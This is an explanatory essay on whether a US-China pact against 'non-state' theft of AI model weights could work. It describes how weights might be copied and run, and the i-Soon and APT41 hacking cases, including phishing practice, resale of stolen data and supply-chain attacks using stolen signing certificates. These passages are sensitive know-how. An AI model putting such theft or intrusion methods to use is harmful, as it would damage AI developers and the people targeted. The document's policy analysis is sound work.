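# Hacking Contractors, Moonlighting Hackers and the Line Between State and Non-State Theft of AI Models

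## What an agreement against non-state model theft assumes

State-sponsored hacking is computer intrusion that a government carries out, orders or pays for, usually to steal information. Some of the hackers are soldiers or intelligence officers. Others work for private companies, freelance or belong to criminal gangs that a security service finds useful, and some of these also steal for themselves. This overlap between state and non-state hacking became a problem for AI policy in 2026, when the United States and China began to discuss keeping advanced AI models from "non-state actors". A non-state pact is an agreement between rival powers that covers only theft or misuse of AI models by non-state actors. It can work only if somebody can tell which thieves are non-state.

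### What a thief takes

The models behind chatbots and coding agents consist of weights, which are numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers set them through training, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and store them in files. Weight theft means copying those files without the developer's permission. It differs from distillation, in which somebody trains a second model on the first one's outputs to copy its abilities without copying the files.

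The files are large but manageable. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose their sizes, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over two hours. A careful thief would go slower, since a spike in traffic might alert the defenders.

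To run the copy, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold all the weights at once. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in a single server, have about 1.1 terabytes in total, slightly more than the trillion-weight model needs. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under US licence in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A thief without a server can try to rent one, though the US Commerce Department moved that same week to restrict Chinese customers' use of chips in overseas data centres. The thief also needs software to run the model, some of which is free, and a description of how the weights fit together, which is usually stored in small files beside them.

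A competent company or a well-funded gang could manage all this, but it could not run thousands of copies at once on one server. That takes a data centre, so governments and large firms would get the most out of stolen weights. A thief with few chips therefore has a reason to try to sell to them.

Once a model's weights have been stolen, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. A developer can watch for abuse by people who use its model over the internet and close their accounts, but it has no such control over someone who holds the weights. Because the developer still has the original, it may not notice the theft. If the police later seize a drive, they cannot show that it held the only copy. The new owner can also train the model further and remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Models whose developers deliberately publish the weights raise the same difficulty. *How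 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that users can modify and run these models without the developer's knowledge or control. An agreement on weight theft therefore has to prevent the first copy or deter thieves and their buyers from taking it.

### The diplomatic record

Bessent brought the phrase "non-state actors" into the public record of the talks. In May 2026, after US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is much vaguer than a protocol. MacCarthy and Schonander, who recount both statements, trace the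 revival of talks to April, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. An earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. By their account, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to trade.

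Bessent's wording doesn't specify how a non-state actor would get a model. A criminal can subscribe to one under a false name, download one whose weights are public, or steal one. The difference matters to China, whose models were almost all open source in mid-2026, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A literal promise to keep models from non-state actors would require China to stop releasing them openly, and they advise Washington not to press for this. A ban on theft would still allow open release. But the United States has more at stake in such a ban than China does, because the strongest closed models are American and a developer that gives its weights away has little to lose to a thief.

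Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Before the leaders met, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, as Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported. Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results.

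The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list appeared on the State Council's website and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two are nearly identical on AI. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

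Neither version of this passage uses or defines the word "non-state" or "theft." Stan notes that the White House also left "incident" undefined. A laboratory that discovered its weights had been copied could not tell from the published wording whether the channel covers its case. Outside government, the industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the two sides draw red lines around several dangers, including model theft and non-state use. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of talks can deliver, and would settle for a regular exchange of technical practice without bargaining.

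Neither side's officials sounded eager to expand the dialogue. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo welcomed further exchanges with Washington but named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

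It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. It added that public statements did not indicate who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

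Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue, non-state actors or stolen models. The governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. A separate meeting of officials remains unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

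### The case for a pact, and Qi Haotian's objection

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Members of both delegations have written essays on whether their governments could work together against misuse of AI by non-state actors. Chan makes the initial case for cooperation in *AI risks from non-state actors*. Chan writes that anyone with a few hundred dollars can use models that program better than nearly all humans, and that such tools may let small groups attempt cyberattacks or biological weapons that once required a state's resources. American and Chinese laboratories make most of the best models, and both countries have power grids, banks and cities to protect.

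Chan proposes that the two governments agree on common guardrails, so that a malicious user cannot switch to the laxer country's models, and that they share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. Chan also wants an emergency channel, because a private group might attack one country and disguise the attack as the other's work. The two governments would need to clear that up quickly, before one of them retaliated. This concern applies directly to theft.

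Zheng Lefeng explains why this subject should be easier to agree on than most. Neither side has to limit its own AI development, only to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties. Nuclear weapons are the precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly addressed states, but over decades governments also made it hard for terrorists to get a bomb by controlling materials, regulating the companies and individuals under their jurisdiction, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that this method would work for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, and thinks two countries would not be enough in any case. Closed weights are a partial exception because they are kept in a limited number of places that can be guarded. This makes their theft more like the nuclear case than most misuse of AI is, at least until the first copy gets out.

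Such a deal is attractive because it assumes that both sides can act against a common enemy without giving anything up. Qi Haotian, who also favours cooperation, undermines that assumption by observing that state and non-state domains "are not insulated from one another". Models, data, skilled people and cloud services cross institutional boundaries, and private companies, research groups and even individual developers often stand between state regulation and non-state use. Qi concludes that promises between governments will not be enough and that industry and research bodies have to take part, somewhat as laboratories and private firms help health authorities detect epidemics.

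Qi is writing about the technology business, but the point is a more serious problem for an agreement against theft. A cloud company that operates in both domains is hard to regulate, while a hacking company that does so may be working for a government even as that government promises to suppress non-state hackers. The two sides could then no longer make the deal without giving anything up, because one of them would lose a supplier.

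### What "non-state" would have to settle

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in conducting the activities the resolution covers. The Council limited the definition to that resolution, but a drafter of an agreement on AI models would probably start from it.

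The test applies to the activity, not the person. That is sensible for a moonlighter, a hacker who works for a state and also hacks for private profit, because the same person can be a state actor and a non-state actor at different times. Investigators would then have to find out which job the person was doing when the weights were stolen. The word "lawful" causes more trouble. If an intelligence officer orders a theft without the legal power to do so, the hacker who obeys has no lawful authority and, on a literal reading of the test, counts as non-state. The government concerned also holds most of the proof of authority, and it can keep a contract secret or deny that it exists.

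In a pact against non-state model theft, the definition of "non-state" would determine whose acts are banned, whom each government has to police at home, and who is blamed after a theft. Suppose a private company in one country breaks into an AI laboratory in another, copies a model's weights and sells them to a ministry in its own country. If the company is non-state, the pact bans the theft and the company's government has to act against the company. That government is answerable for poor policing at most. If the company is an arm of the state, the pact does not cover the theft, and the victim has to complain on other grounds.

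A government could also classify the same hacking company differently depending on who asks. It might privately treat the company as its own when the local police consider a raid, then call it a criminal gang when a foreign ambassador asks for an explanation. International law has separate rules on when a state is responsible for what private people do, and a state that wants to invoke them must first find out who carried out the intrusion. Identifying the intruder and determining whether a state is responsible are both called attribution.

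Three state organs, meaning bodies whose acts legally count as the state's own, matter most in the Chinese cases. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service and handles espionage abroad and counter-intelligence at home. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the national police. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces and has its own cyber units. A contractor is a person or company that any of these organs pays to hack or to supply tools, access or stolen data.

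Labels such as "private company" reveal little about whether a thief was acting for one of these bodies. Four questions get closer:

- Who chose the target? An order from a state organ points to the state. Some hackers steal first, without an order, and look for a buyer afterwards, which is hacking on speculation. They chose the target themselves, even if the buyer turns out to be a ministry.
- Who paid? The money may be a salary, a fee under a contract, a price for one batch of data or a ransom from the victim, and only the last has no obvious link to a customer.
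- Who received what the thief took? With weights this may be unusually informative, because few buyers have the chips to exploit them fully. A thief can also keep a copy, or sell the same file twice.
- Who could have stopped it? A government may have ordered nothing and paid nothing and still have known the thief's name and address. A criminal whom a state shields from arrest, often in return for services, is a protected criminal.

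In simple cases, the answers to the four questions agree. An MSS officer who steals weights on orders, for a salary, and hands them to the MSS is a state thief. A gang that steals for ransom while its own country's police hunt for it is not. But suppose the company in the earlier example chose the laboratory itself, hoping to sell the weights. Nobody in government chose the target, but a ministry paid for the weights and now has them, and the police could have closed the company down at any time. Whether that theft is "non-state" depends on which of the four questions the drafters choose to count.

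## i-Soon: a Chinese company that hacked to order and on speculation

i-Soon, a private Chinese firm registered as Anxun Information Technology, is a real company that resembles the one in that example. It hacked foreign governments and organisations for police and intelligence offices, sometimes before any office had asked. The known cases involve emails and government data, not AI models. But outsiders know an unusual amount about how i-Soon chose its targets and found its customers, because somebody posted its internal files online in February 2024 and US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in March 2025.

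Wu Haibo founded i-Soon in Shanghai in 2010. HarfangLab, a French security firm, traces Wu's career back to the Green Army, a group of patriotic hackers formed in 1997. *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak* (Kwiatkowski, 2024) recounts that i-Soon opened a subsidiary in the south-western city of Chengdu for research and hacking in 2015, then two more to find business in other regions. Registration papers listed 72 employees, and about 100 people worked there by the time of the leak. The company was a certified supplier of "technologies, tools or equipment" to the cyber security bureau of the MPS, China's police ministry, a description that doesn't mention hacking.

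### The files on GitHub

On 16 February 2024, an anonymous account began uploading i-Soon's files to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* reports that the person responsible had registered an email address for the purpose a month earlier. The files were images, screenshots, dozens of marketing documents, and thousands of messages exchanged by employees and clients on the Chinese app WeChat. An analyst in Taiwan found the files and told others on social media.

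Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. SentinelOne's analysts thought the leaked material was selected to embarrass the company, which would fit an unhappy employee. If so, the leaker had a reason to leave out good news, and the business may have been doing better than the leak suggests.

Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reported that the files list the access i-Soon gained in each intrusion and the types of data exposed, but include no raw stolen data. Analysts therefore had to judge authenticity indirectly. SentinelOne at first called the question "still undecided", although the malware, the servers that controlled it and the victims matched intrusions that security firms already knew about. In Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, John Hultquist of Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence business, saw "every reason to believe" that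 the data came from a real contractor. An unnamed French consultant thought this likely but warned that the files could be planted bait. Two i-Soon employees later told the Associated Press that the files were genuine.

Further support came in March 2025 from ESET, a security company that had been tracking an espionage team it calls FishMonger. According to Channel Post MEA's *ESET Research Reveals Operation FishMedley by China’s FishMonger and I-SOON*, ESET independently confirmed that i-Soon ran the team. In 2022 FishMonger attacked targets including government bodies in Taiwan and Thailand, Catholic charities in Hungary and the United States, and a think tank in France. The insiders' accounts, malware records and ESET's separate investigation all agree, so a wholesale forgery is very unlikely, though some claims in the sales brochures may still be false.

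### Contracts, prices and pay

One of the leaked images is a list of 32 contracts from about 2016 to 2018. *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency* (Goto and Seto, 2025) counts 18 that i-Soon had labelled "public security", meaning the police. Most of the police and state security contracts were ultimately for local offices of the MPS or the MSS, some of which bought through front companies. An investigator with i-Soon's bank records might therefore find a payment from an obscure private firm and nothing linking it to a ministry.

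i-Soon earned modest sums for stolen data. Another document lists hacked organisations and the fees they brought in. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry earned $55,000, and data from other ministries earned less. Past intrusions could also help i-Soon win contracts, even if nobody bought the data. When it sought work in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, it told potential customers that it had hacked counterterrorism centres in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

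i-Soon also sold equipment and software. SentinelOne describes a device disguised as a power bank that sent data from the victim's network back to the hackers. Other products could break into Outlook mailboxes or take over accounts on the social network X. Bernsen (2024), in *Same Same, but Different*, concluded that Chinese cyber mercenaries might have more in common than expected with NSO Group and Hacking Team, two firms known for selling spyware to governments.

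Employees complained of low pay, gambled at mahjong in the office and hoped for jobs at Qi An Xin, a rival Chinese security company. Hotham and Teng of the news agency AFP found screenshots of an employee arguing with a supervisor about salary. Krebs on Security reports that the founders discussed flagging sales and the need for more contracts. There is less evidence that customers left bills unpaid. The newsletter *Leak Plugged of Chinese Hacker Data?* quotes a drunk employee who wanted to leave the police business because it brought "too much heartache" and still no money. The police may have been slow to pay or may just have bought too little.

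SentinelOne concluded that i-Soon competed for low-value hacking contracts from many government agencies. That seems hard to reconcile with its 2021 revenue, which US prosecutors put at tens of millions of dollars. The highest price prosecutors give for a hacked email inbox is about $75,000, and at that price i-Soon would have had to sell about 270 inboxes a year to earn even $20 million. Much of the money probably came from software, training and larger contracts, while single break-ins were lower-priced work.

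### What US prosecutors allege

The indictment charges ten people with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions and wire fraud from about 2016 to 2023. Eight were i-Soon leaders and employees, including Wu, and two were MPS officers, Wang Liyu of Chengdu and Sheng Jing of Shenzhen. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times, and its executives expected revenue to reach about $75 million by 2025.

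Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. It charged them the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each inbox it broke into, and more to analyse the contents. The number 43 may come from i-Soon itself, since Goto and Seto found that its old website advertised relationships with approximately 43 local police agencies. Prosecutors use the same number for police and intelligence bureaus combined, so "dozens" is safer than an exact count.

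Much of the hacking relied on spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a chosen person and tries to get them to open a malicious link or type a password into a fake page. i-Soon's written rules barred staff from sending messages in batches, which are easier to detect, and required them to chat with the target before sending a link.

The company also taught police officers to hack on their own and sold them the tools. Prosecutors say the MPS used i-Soon's Gmail tool in 2018 to break into the account of an employee at a Manhattan newspaper. In a case like this, the state agency takes part in the break-in, and the company's role is closer to that of an arms dealer.

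According to prosecutors, i-Soon's own staff sometimes hacked a particular target at the request of an MSS or MPS officer. At other times, the company hacked on its own initiative and then sold, or tried to sell, what it had stolen to different bureaus.

### Hacking to order: Newspaper-1

The indictment gives many victims code names. Newspaper-1 is a New York publication that opposes the Chinese Communist Party. Prosecutors say that in December 2016 Wang, the Chengdu officer, directed i-Soon to attack its website, and that the company took the site offline for a time by flooding it with traffic. But in a later passage they describe Wang ordering an attack that same month on a different victim, a news service that the US government funds. There may have been two attacks, or the drafters may have confused the names.

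A more serious intrusion followed in May 2017. On about 5 May, Wang gave i-Soon the username and password of the website's administrator. By 9 May an i-Soon employee, Liang Guodong, had copied emails belonging to the chief editor and a vice president. The officer was therefore helping with the intrusion as well as being i-Soon's customer.

Four months later, Sheng, the officer in Shenzhen, wanted to know who inside China had been reading the newspaper. i-Soon still had records from its earlier breach, including visitors' internet addresses, so it did not need to break in again. It picked out the Chinese addresses, which could help the police locate dissidents, and sold them to the MPS in a spreadsheet.

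If these allegations are accurate, the Newspaper-1 intrusion is fairly easy to classify as state hacking. Police officers chose the victim, helped with the intrusion, received the results and paid for at least some of them, although the hackers worked for a private company. But the spreadsheet suggests that a contractor may keep what it steals and use it again for another client.

Prosecutors describe a similar reuse in Hong Kong. In February 2017, i-Soon broke into a newspaper executive's email account on police instructions and gave the data to Wang. In May it gave data from the same account to a second ministry, the MSS. Nothing in the charges suggests that the police had agreed to share.

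### Hacking on speculation: Organization-1

Organization-1 is an American religious body with millions of members that has sent missionaries to China and criticised the Chinese government. i-Soon employees broke into its email server before 2022 and again in 2022 or 2023. The second time, they gained access to about 200 email addresses of executives and employees. Members of the alleged conspiracy then tried to sell the MSS and the MPS access to the inboxes, which led to "further interest and direction" from at least one of the ministries.

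Prosecutors don't say what the buyers offered or whether anybody paid. At i-Soon's usual prices, 200 inboxes would have been worth between $2 million and $15 million, although no bureau was likely to want them all.

The company had to persuade buyers that it had something they needed. In July 2022, it allegedly got into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly, copied data and offered the stolen emails to several MSS branch offices. As a sample, the sellers used a message to an Assembly member's office from followers of a religious group banned in China, which could show even an intelligence officer with no prior interest in the Assembly why the emails were useful.

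When i-Soon hacked on speculation, its staff could pick targets likely to interest customers, because they knew from earlier orders which churches, newspapers and foreign ministries those customers cared about. In August 2017, two employees drew up a list of organisations that had criticised the Communist Party, and the company later attacked one of those organisations. The government can influence the choice of targets by being a predictable buyer, without any officer giving an order that an investigator could find.

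The Organization-1 case also makes it harder to say who chose the target, because prosecutors say the company hacked first and a state body gave direction later. If a company broke into an AI laboratory on its own initiative and offered the access to a ministry, which then asked it to copy the weights, the state would have ordered the theft but not the break-in. A definition of "non-state" based only on how an intrusion began would wrongly classify the whole operation as non-state.

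### Employees who left

In October 2017, i-Soon employees including Wu and Liang sent phishing emails to more than a hundred accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which collects military intelligence for the Pentagon, but the attempt failed. By May 2018 Liang had left the company but was allegedly still phishing US agencies, this time targeting about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its International Trade Administration. The emails linked to fake copies of the agencies' sign-in pages. This attempt also failed, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity besides the password.

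Prosecutors don't say who, if anyone, wanted the Commerce Department's emails. Liang may have had a customer, hoped to find one or continued to help i-Soon. The registration of a website that i-Soon used for hacking listed an email address associated with Liang until about October 2018, months after the Commerce emails. A defender who traced the phishing to Liang's infrastructure could easily have blamed i-Soon, which no longer employed Liang.

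Chen Cheng, i-Soon's chief operating officer, is a similar but more senior case. Prosecutors describe Chen as a former employee by November 2022, when Chen tried to sell the MSS access to inboxes at South Korea's foreign ministry. A person they call only a "close associate" of i-Soon had broken in and provided samples. The associate never got back into the accounts, so Chen was offering access that the sellers could no longer deliver. Four years earlier, while still at i-Soon, Chen had allegedly sold the MSS access to Taiwanese foreign ministry inboxes that a close associate had obtained.

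These deals depended on a person who could hack, a person who knew MSS officers, and trust between the two. They had little to do with i-Soon as an organisation, so closing it would not remove the skills or the contacts. On the day the charges became public, the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) similarly described China's contractors as an ecosystem with "formal and informal connections" to the government. That ecosystem includes freelancers such as Zhou Shuai, who once worked in i-Soon's consulting division, and Yin Kecheng, from whom Zhou obtained stolen data to sell.

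### How much rests on the prosecutors' word

i-Soon's own files are good evidence that it hacked for pay, that local police and intelligence offices were its main customers, and that single jobs were cheap. The American part of the story is another matter. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, note that the Associated Press's earlier reporting on the leak had found mainly governments such as those of India, Taiwan and Mongolia among the targets, and little about the United States. The attacks on Newspaper-1 and Organization-1, and the roles of Wang and Sheng, rest on the indictment.

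The leak contains only limited evidence that i-Soon hacked without orders. In one chat that SentinelOne describes, an employee had hacked a university that was not on the target list, and the supervisor dismissed it as an accident. This shows that staff could stray from their instructions without getting into much trouble, but not that the company stole the university's data to sell it.

Prosecutors are therefore the main source for the sales attempts. The indictment contains pictures of i-Soon's software but not the messages or payment records behind the allegations, and no court has tested them. There is still some reason to believe this part. The headline and officials' statements in the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, present i-Soon as working on behalf of the Chinese government.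 Hacks on the company's own initiative complicate that message, so prosecutors would have had little to gain by inventing them.

### Dozens of buyers and central control

i-Soon sold stolen data to bureaus that, according to prosecutors, sometimes operated independently of one another. Each had its own cases to solve and could make its own purchases. If one office turned down a set of stolen emails, i-Soon could offer them to another, which might be investigating the religious group or exile named in them. A single national agency that bought all the stolen data in China could have told contractors what it wanted and refused everything else.

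A rough calculation shows how much having many potential buyers helps a seller. Suppose each bureau has only a 5% chance of wanting a given batch of data, and the bureaus decide independently. A company that steals the data before finding a buyer will usually fail to sell it if there is only one bureau to approach, but with 43 bureaus, the chance that at least one will buy is about 89%. The 5% is made up, and real bureaus have overlapping interests, but the calculation explains why a company with many potential buyers might hack without an order. Copying costs almost nothing, so the company can also sell the same data twice.

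Customers seem to have understood this. In one leaked chat that Hotham and Teng describe, someone passes on a client's request for exclusive access to several government offices in an unnamed country, including the prime minister's. A buyer would only need to ask for exclusivity if the seller might otherwise offer the same access to others.

Competition among contractors probably also encourages hacking on speculation. A company that wins only small contracts, and whose staff are looking for better jobs, has spare skills and needs cash. It can fill the gaps between contracts by stealing things that might sell. SentinelOne's analysts concluded that when a hacking group is really a contractor, its past targets are a poor guide to its future ones, since a new customer can bring new targets.

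Sources disagree about how this arrangement affects Beijing's control. US prosecutors allege that the MSS and MPS used private companies to obscure their own involvement, and the FBI says the arrangement gives the Chinese government "plausible deniability". Goto and Seto put more weight on the autonomy of local agencies, and conclude that Chinese state-sponsored hacking is not necessarily under centralised control. Both accounts can be true, but they have different implications for a non-state pact. If the ministries use companies mainly to hide their own role, leaders in Beijing could stop the hacking when a deal gave them enough reason to. If local offices make their own decisions, leaders could sign in good faith and still be unable to stop it.

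If Beijing ordered every bureau to stop commissioning break-ins at foreign AI companies, a bureau could obey and still buy material that a contractor had stolen unasked. If questioned by superiors, its officials could truthfully say they hadn't ordered the theft. Beijing would have to ban the purchases too, and then detect deals that local offices sometimes made through front companies.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) certified i-Soon as a supplier and could presumably withdraw the certificate. The police can also arrest hackers who work without permission. But the ministry was also one of i-Soon's main customers. A bureau that shut the company down would lose a source of information and might expose its own purchases.

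Model weights would probably sell somewhat differently. Few local bureaus have the chips to run them, so a contractor that stole a model without an order would have fewer potential buyers. The most likely buyers would be large, well-funded bodies, which central leaders may find easier to supervise. But a single sale could bring in far more than a stolen inbox, and a contractor might try technology companies as well as ministries.

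### Denials, sanctions and the company's fate

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations without discussing them in detail. In February 2024, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told AFP that the ministry was "not aware" of the case, and that China opposes all cyberattacks and cracks down on them under its laws. When the US charges appeared, Liu Pengyu, a Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington, suggested they were a "smear" and asked for conclusions based on sufficient evidence.

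If Mao's statement is taken at face value, i-Soon's hackers are criminals and the Chinese police should pursue them. A year later, Tucker and Kang found in Chinese corporate records that the company had shrunk and moved offices but was still operating. They quote the analyst Mei Danowski, who wrote that i-Soon was struggling to survive and that Chinese state agencies regard such a company as "disposable". Its customers could let it fail and buy from a competitor.

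All ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and a trial is unlikely unless one of them travels to a country that would extradite them. The United States also seized i-Soon's main web domain and offered up to $10 million for information, as Security Affairs' *U.S. Department of Justice (DoJ) charges 12 Chinese nationals* reported. Britain sanctioned the company in December 2025. Beijing called the sanctions "political manipulation", according to Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025). The European Union sanctioned i-Soon, Wu and Chen on 16 March 2026, and China's foreign ministry told Brussels to "correct its erroneous approach", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Sanctions Chinese and Iranian Companies for Cyberattacks* (2026).

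The case seems to have resurfaced in November 2026. On 26 November, EconoTimes' *White House Says Department of Justice Charged 12 Chinese Hackers* reported a White House statement about charges against 12 Chinese hackers and law enforcement officers for global campaigns against US agencies. The statement named none of them. These are almost certainly the charges of March 2025, when the Justice Department announced cases against the ten people in the i-Soon indictment plus Zhou and Yin. The White House used nearly the same words as the department's 2025 release, which is preserved in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*.

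Western governments have described i-Soon differently. American officials call its work state-sponsored hacking. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026) calls i-Soon a company that offers "hacking-for-hire" services, holds it responsible for attacks on critical infrastructure and for selling classified information, and mentions that it profits from the work. The reasons for the listing don't name any customer, Chinese or otherwise. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) presents the sanctions as a measure against a "private cyber offensive ecosystem". The EU may well believe that i-Soon worked for the Chinese state, since it can sanction a company for its actions without settling who hired it. But someone who had only the European text, and not the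 American charges, would probably classify i-Soon as a non-state actor.

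## APT41: spying for the state and stealing for profit

i-Soon sometimes hacked without an order, but it stole things that it hoped to sell to the government. The hackers known as APT41 seem to have gone further. They spied on targets that would interest Beijing, and they also robbed video game companies, used other people's computers to make cryptocurrency and demanded ransoms. Those crimes had no obvious government customer. If the evidence holds, some of these hackers were moonlighters.

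### A name invented by analysts

APT41 is a label that the American security company FireEye assigned in August 2019, not a name any organisation uses for itself. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term that security companies generally use for state-sponsored hacking groups. FireEye later renamed itself Mandiant and became part of Google, so its study of the group now circulates as Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation*.

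Analysts rarely see the people behind an intrusion, only the malware, rented servers, email addresses and times of activity. When several intrusions have enough of these in common, analysts group them under one name, and deciding which intrusions belong takes judgement. For example, Fred Plan, who worked on the study, explained in The CyberWire's *The fuzzy boundaries of APT41* (2019) that several groups used the Winnti malware, though researchers had long believed that only one did. He said this discovery was a large part of the reason for redrawing the boundaries. Other companies draw them differently. The Thai agency ETDA lists ten names that other organisations use for APT41, and two of them, Blackfly and Grayfly, come from the same company, Symantec.

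A claim about APT41's motives therefore covers all the activity that analysts have put in the cluster. If they had combined a team of spies with a separate team of thieves who borrowed the spies' tools, APT41 would appear to have two motives even though nobody in it had both. Plan's colleague Nalani Fraser told The CyberWire that the analysts were "baffled" by their finding and compared notes with other organisations to check it. To show moonlighting, they needed signs that the same people did both kinds of work.

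### Game companies and government targets

Mandiant traced the activity to 2012, when individual members mostly attacked video game companies for money. The early attacks were fairly simple, and some exploited the rules of games sold mainly in China. Later the hackers reached the databases that recorded how much virtual currency each player owned. In one case they generated tens of millions of dollars of a game's currency in under three hours and spread it over more than 1,000 accounts, most likely to sell it. How much real money they made is unknown. Fraser said in CyberScoop's *Meet APT41, the Chinese hackers moonlighting for personal gain* that the thefts were smaller than North Korea's.

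At one game company, the hackers apparently couldn't turn the currency into cash and tried ransomware instead, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays. They used a criminal service that charged 20% of any ransom, but a typing mistake prevented the ransomware from running.

By 2014 the group was also spying. Over the next few years it broke into medical device makers, technology companies and telecoms firms, where it looked for call records. It got into a hotel's reservation system two weeks before senior Chinese officials stayed there, and sent malicious emails to pro-democracy media in Hong Kong. Most of this would have been of little use to a thief. The group's espionage targets also changed from year to year while its attacks on game companies continued, which Plan thought consistent with a contractor whose government assignments begin and end.

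### The evidence for moonlighting

In 2009, somebody using the name Zhang Xuguang advertised hacking services on Chinese forums and listed online hours from 4 p.m. to 6 a.m. Mandiant connected Zhang to APT41 because the same aliases appeared in the registrations of websites that the group used in early attacks. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese hackers ‘moonlight’ using ransomware for personal profit* (2019) called the hours "circumstantial evidence of moonlighting". The evidence is weak because the advertisement predates the group's known espionage by several years. It shows that Zhang hacked for hire and kept late hours, but not that Zhang had a government job during the day.

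APT41's hackers were most active at game companies between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. Chinese time, and at other targets between 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. These hours would fit people who did their official work first and their own afterwards. But the two periods overlap for four hours, the figures combine several years of activity, and analysts found that the group prepared some of its crime malware during its usual espionage hours. The hackers may also have worked at night because most of the game companies were in East Asia, where the staff would have gone home.

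The hackers also used espionage malware to make money. Two of their programs, HOMEUNIX and PHOTO, were not publicly available, and only Chinese espionage groups were known to use them. An unrelated criminal gang would have had trouble getting them. But at least 14 Chinese espionage groups had used HOMEUNIX, so its use does not identify a particular team. A shared email account is more specific evidence. Somebody used the same account to send malicious messages to a Taiwanese newspaper in August 2016 and a cryptocurrency exchange in June 2018.

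Mandiant had high confidence that APT41 worked for the Chinese state and also stole for personal gain, but only moderate confidence that its members were contractors. It reasoned that state employees would be less likely to use espionage tools for private theft over several years, because they could expect closer scrutiny and punishment. That assumes their supervisors were paying attention, which is uncertain. Mandiant allows that APT41 may instead have been a full-time state team that earned money on the side.

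### How game companies prepared the way for larger attacks

In a supply-chain attack, hackers break into a software company that their victims trust and add malicious code to one of its products, which the company then delivers to its customers. The customers' computers may reject the altered program unless it has a valid digital signature, which shows who made it.

The hackers gained practice at every step by attacking game companies. In October 2012 they used stolen passwords to get through an intermediary machine into a studio's production environment, where it builds and runs its games. With such access, they could alter a game before release and use the studio's signing certificate to make the altered version look genuine. Mandiant counted at least 19 certificates that the group misused, most from game studios in East Asia, though it could not rule out that the hackers had bought some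 on the black market.

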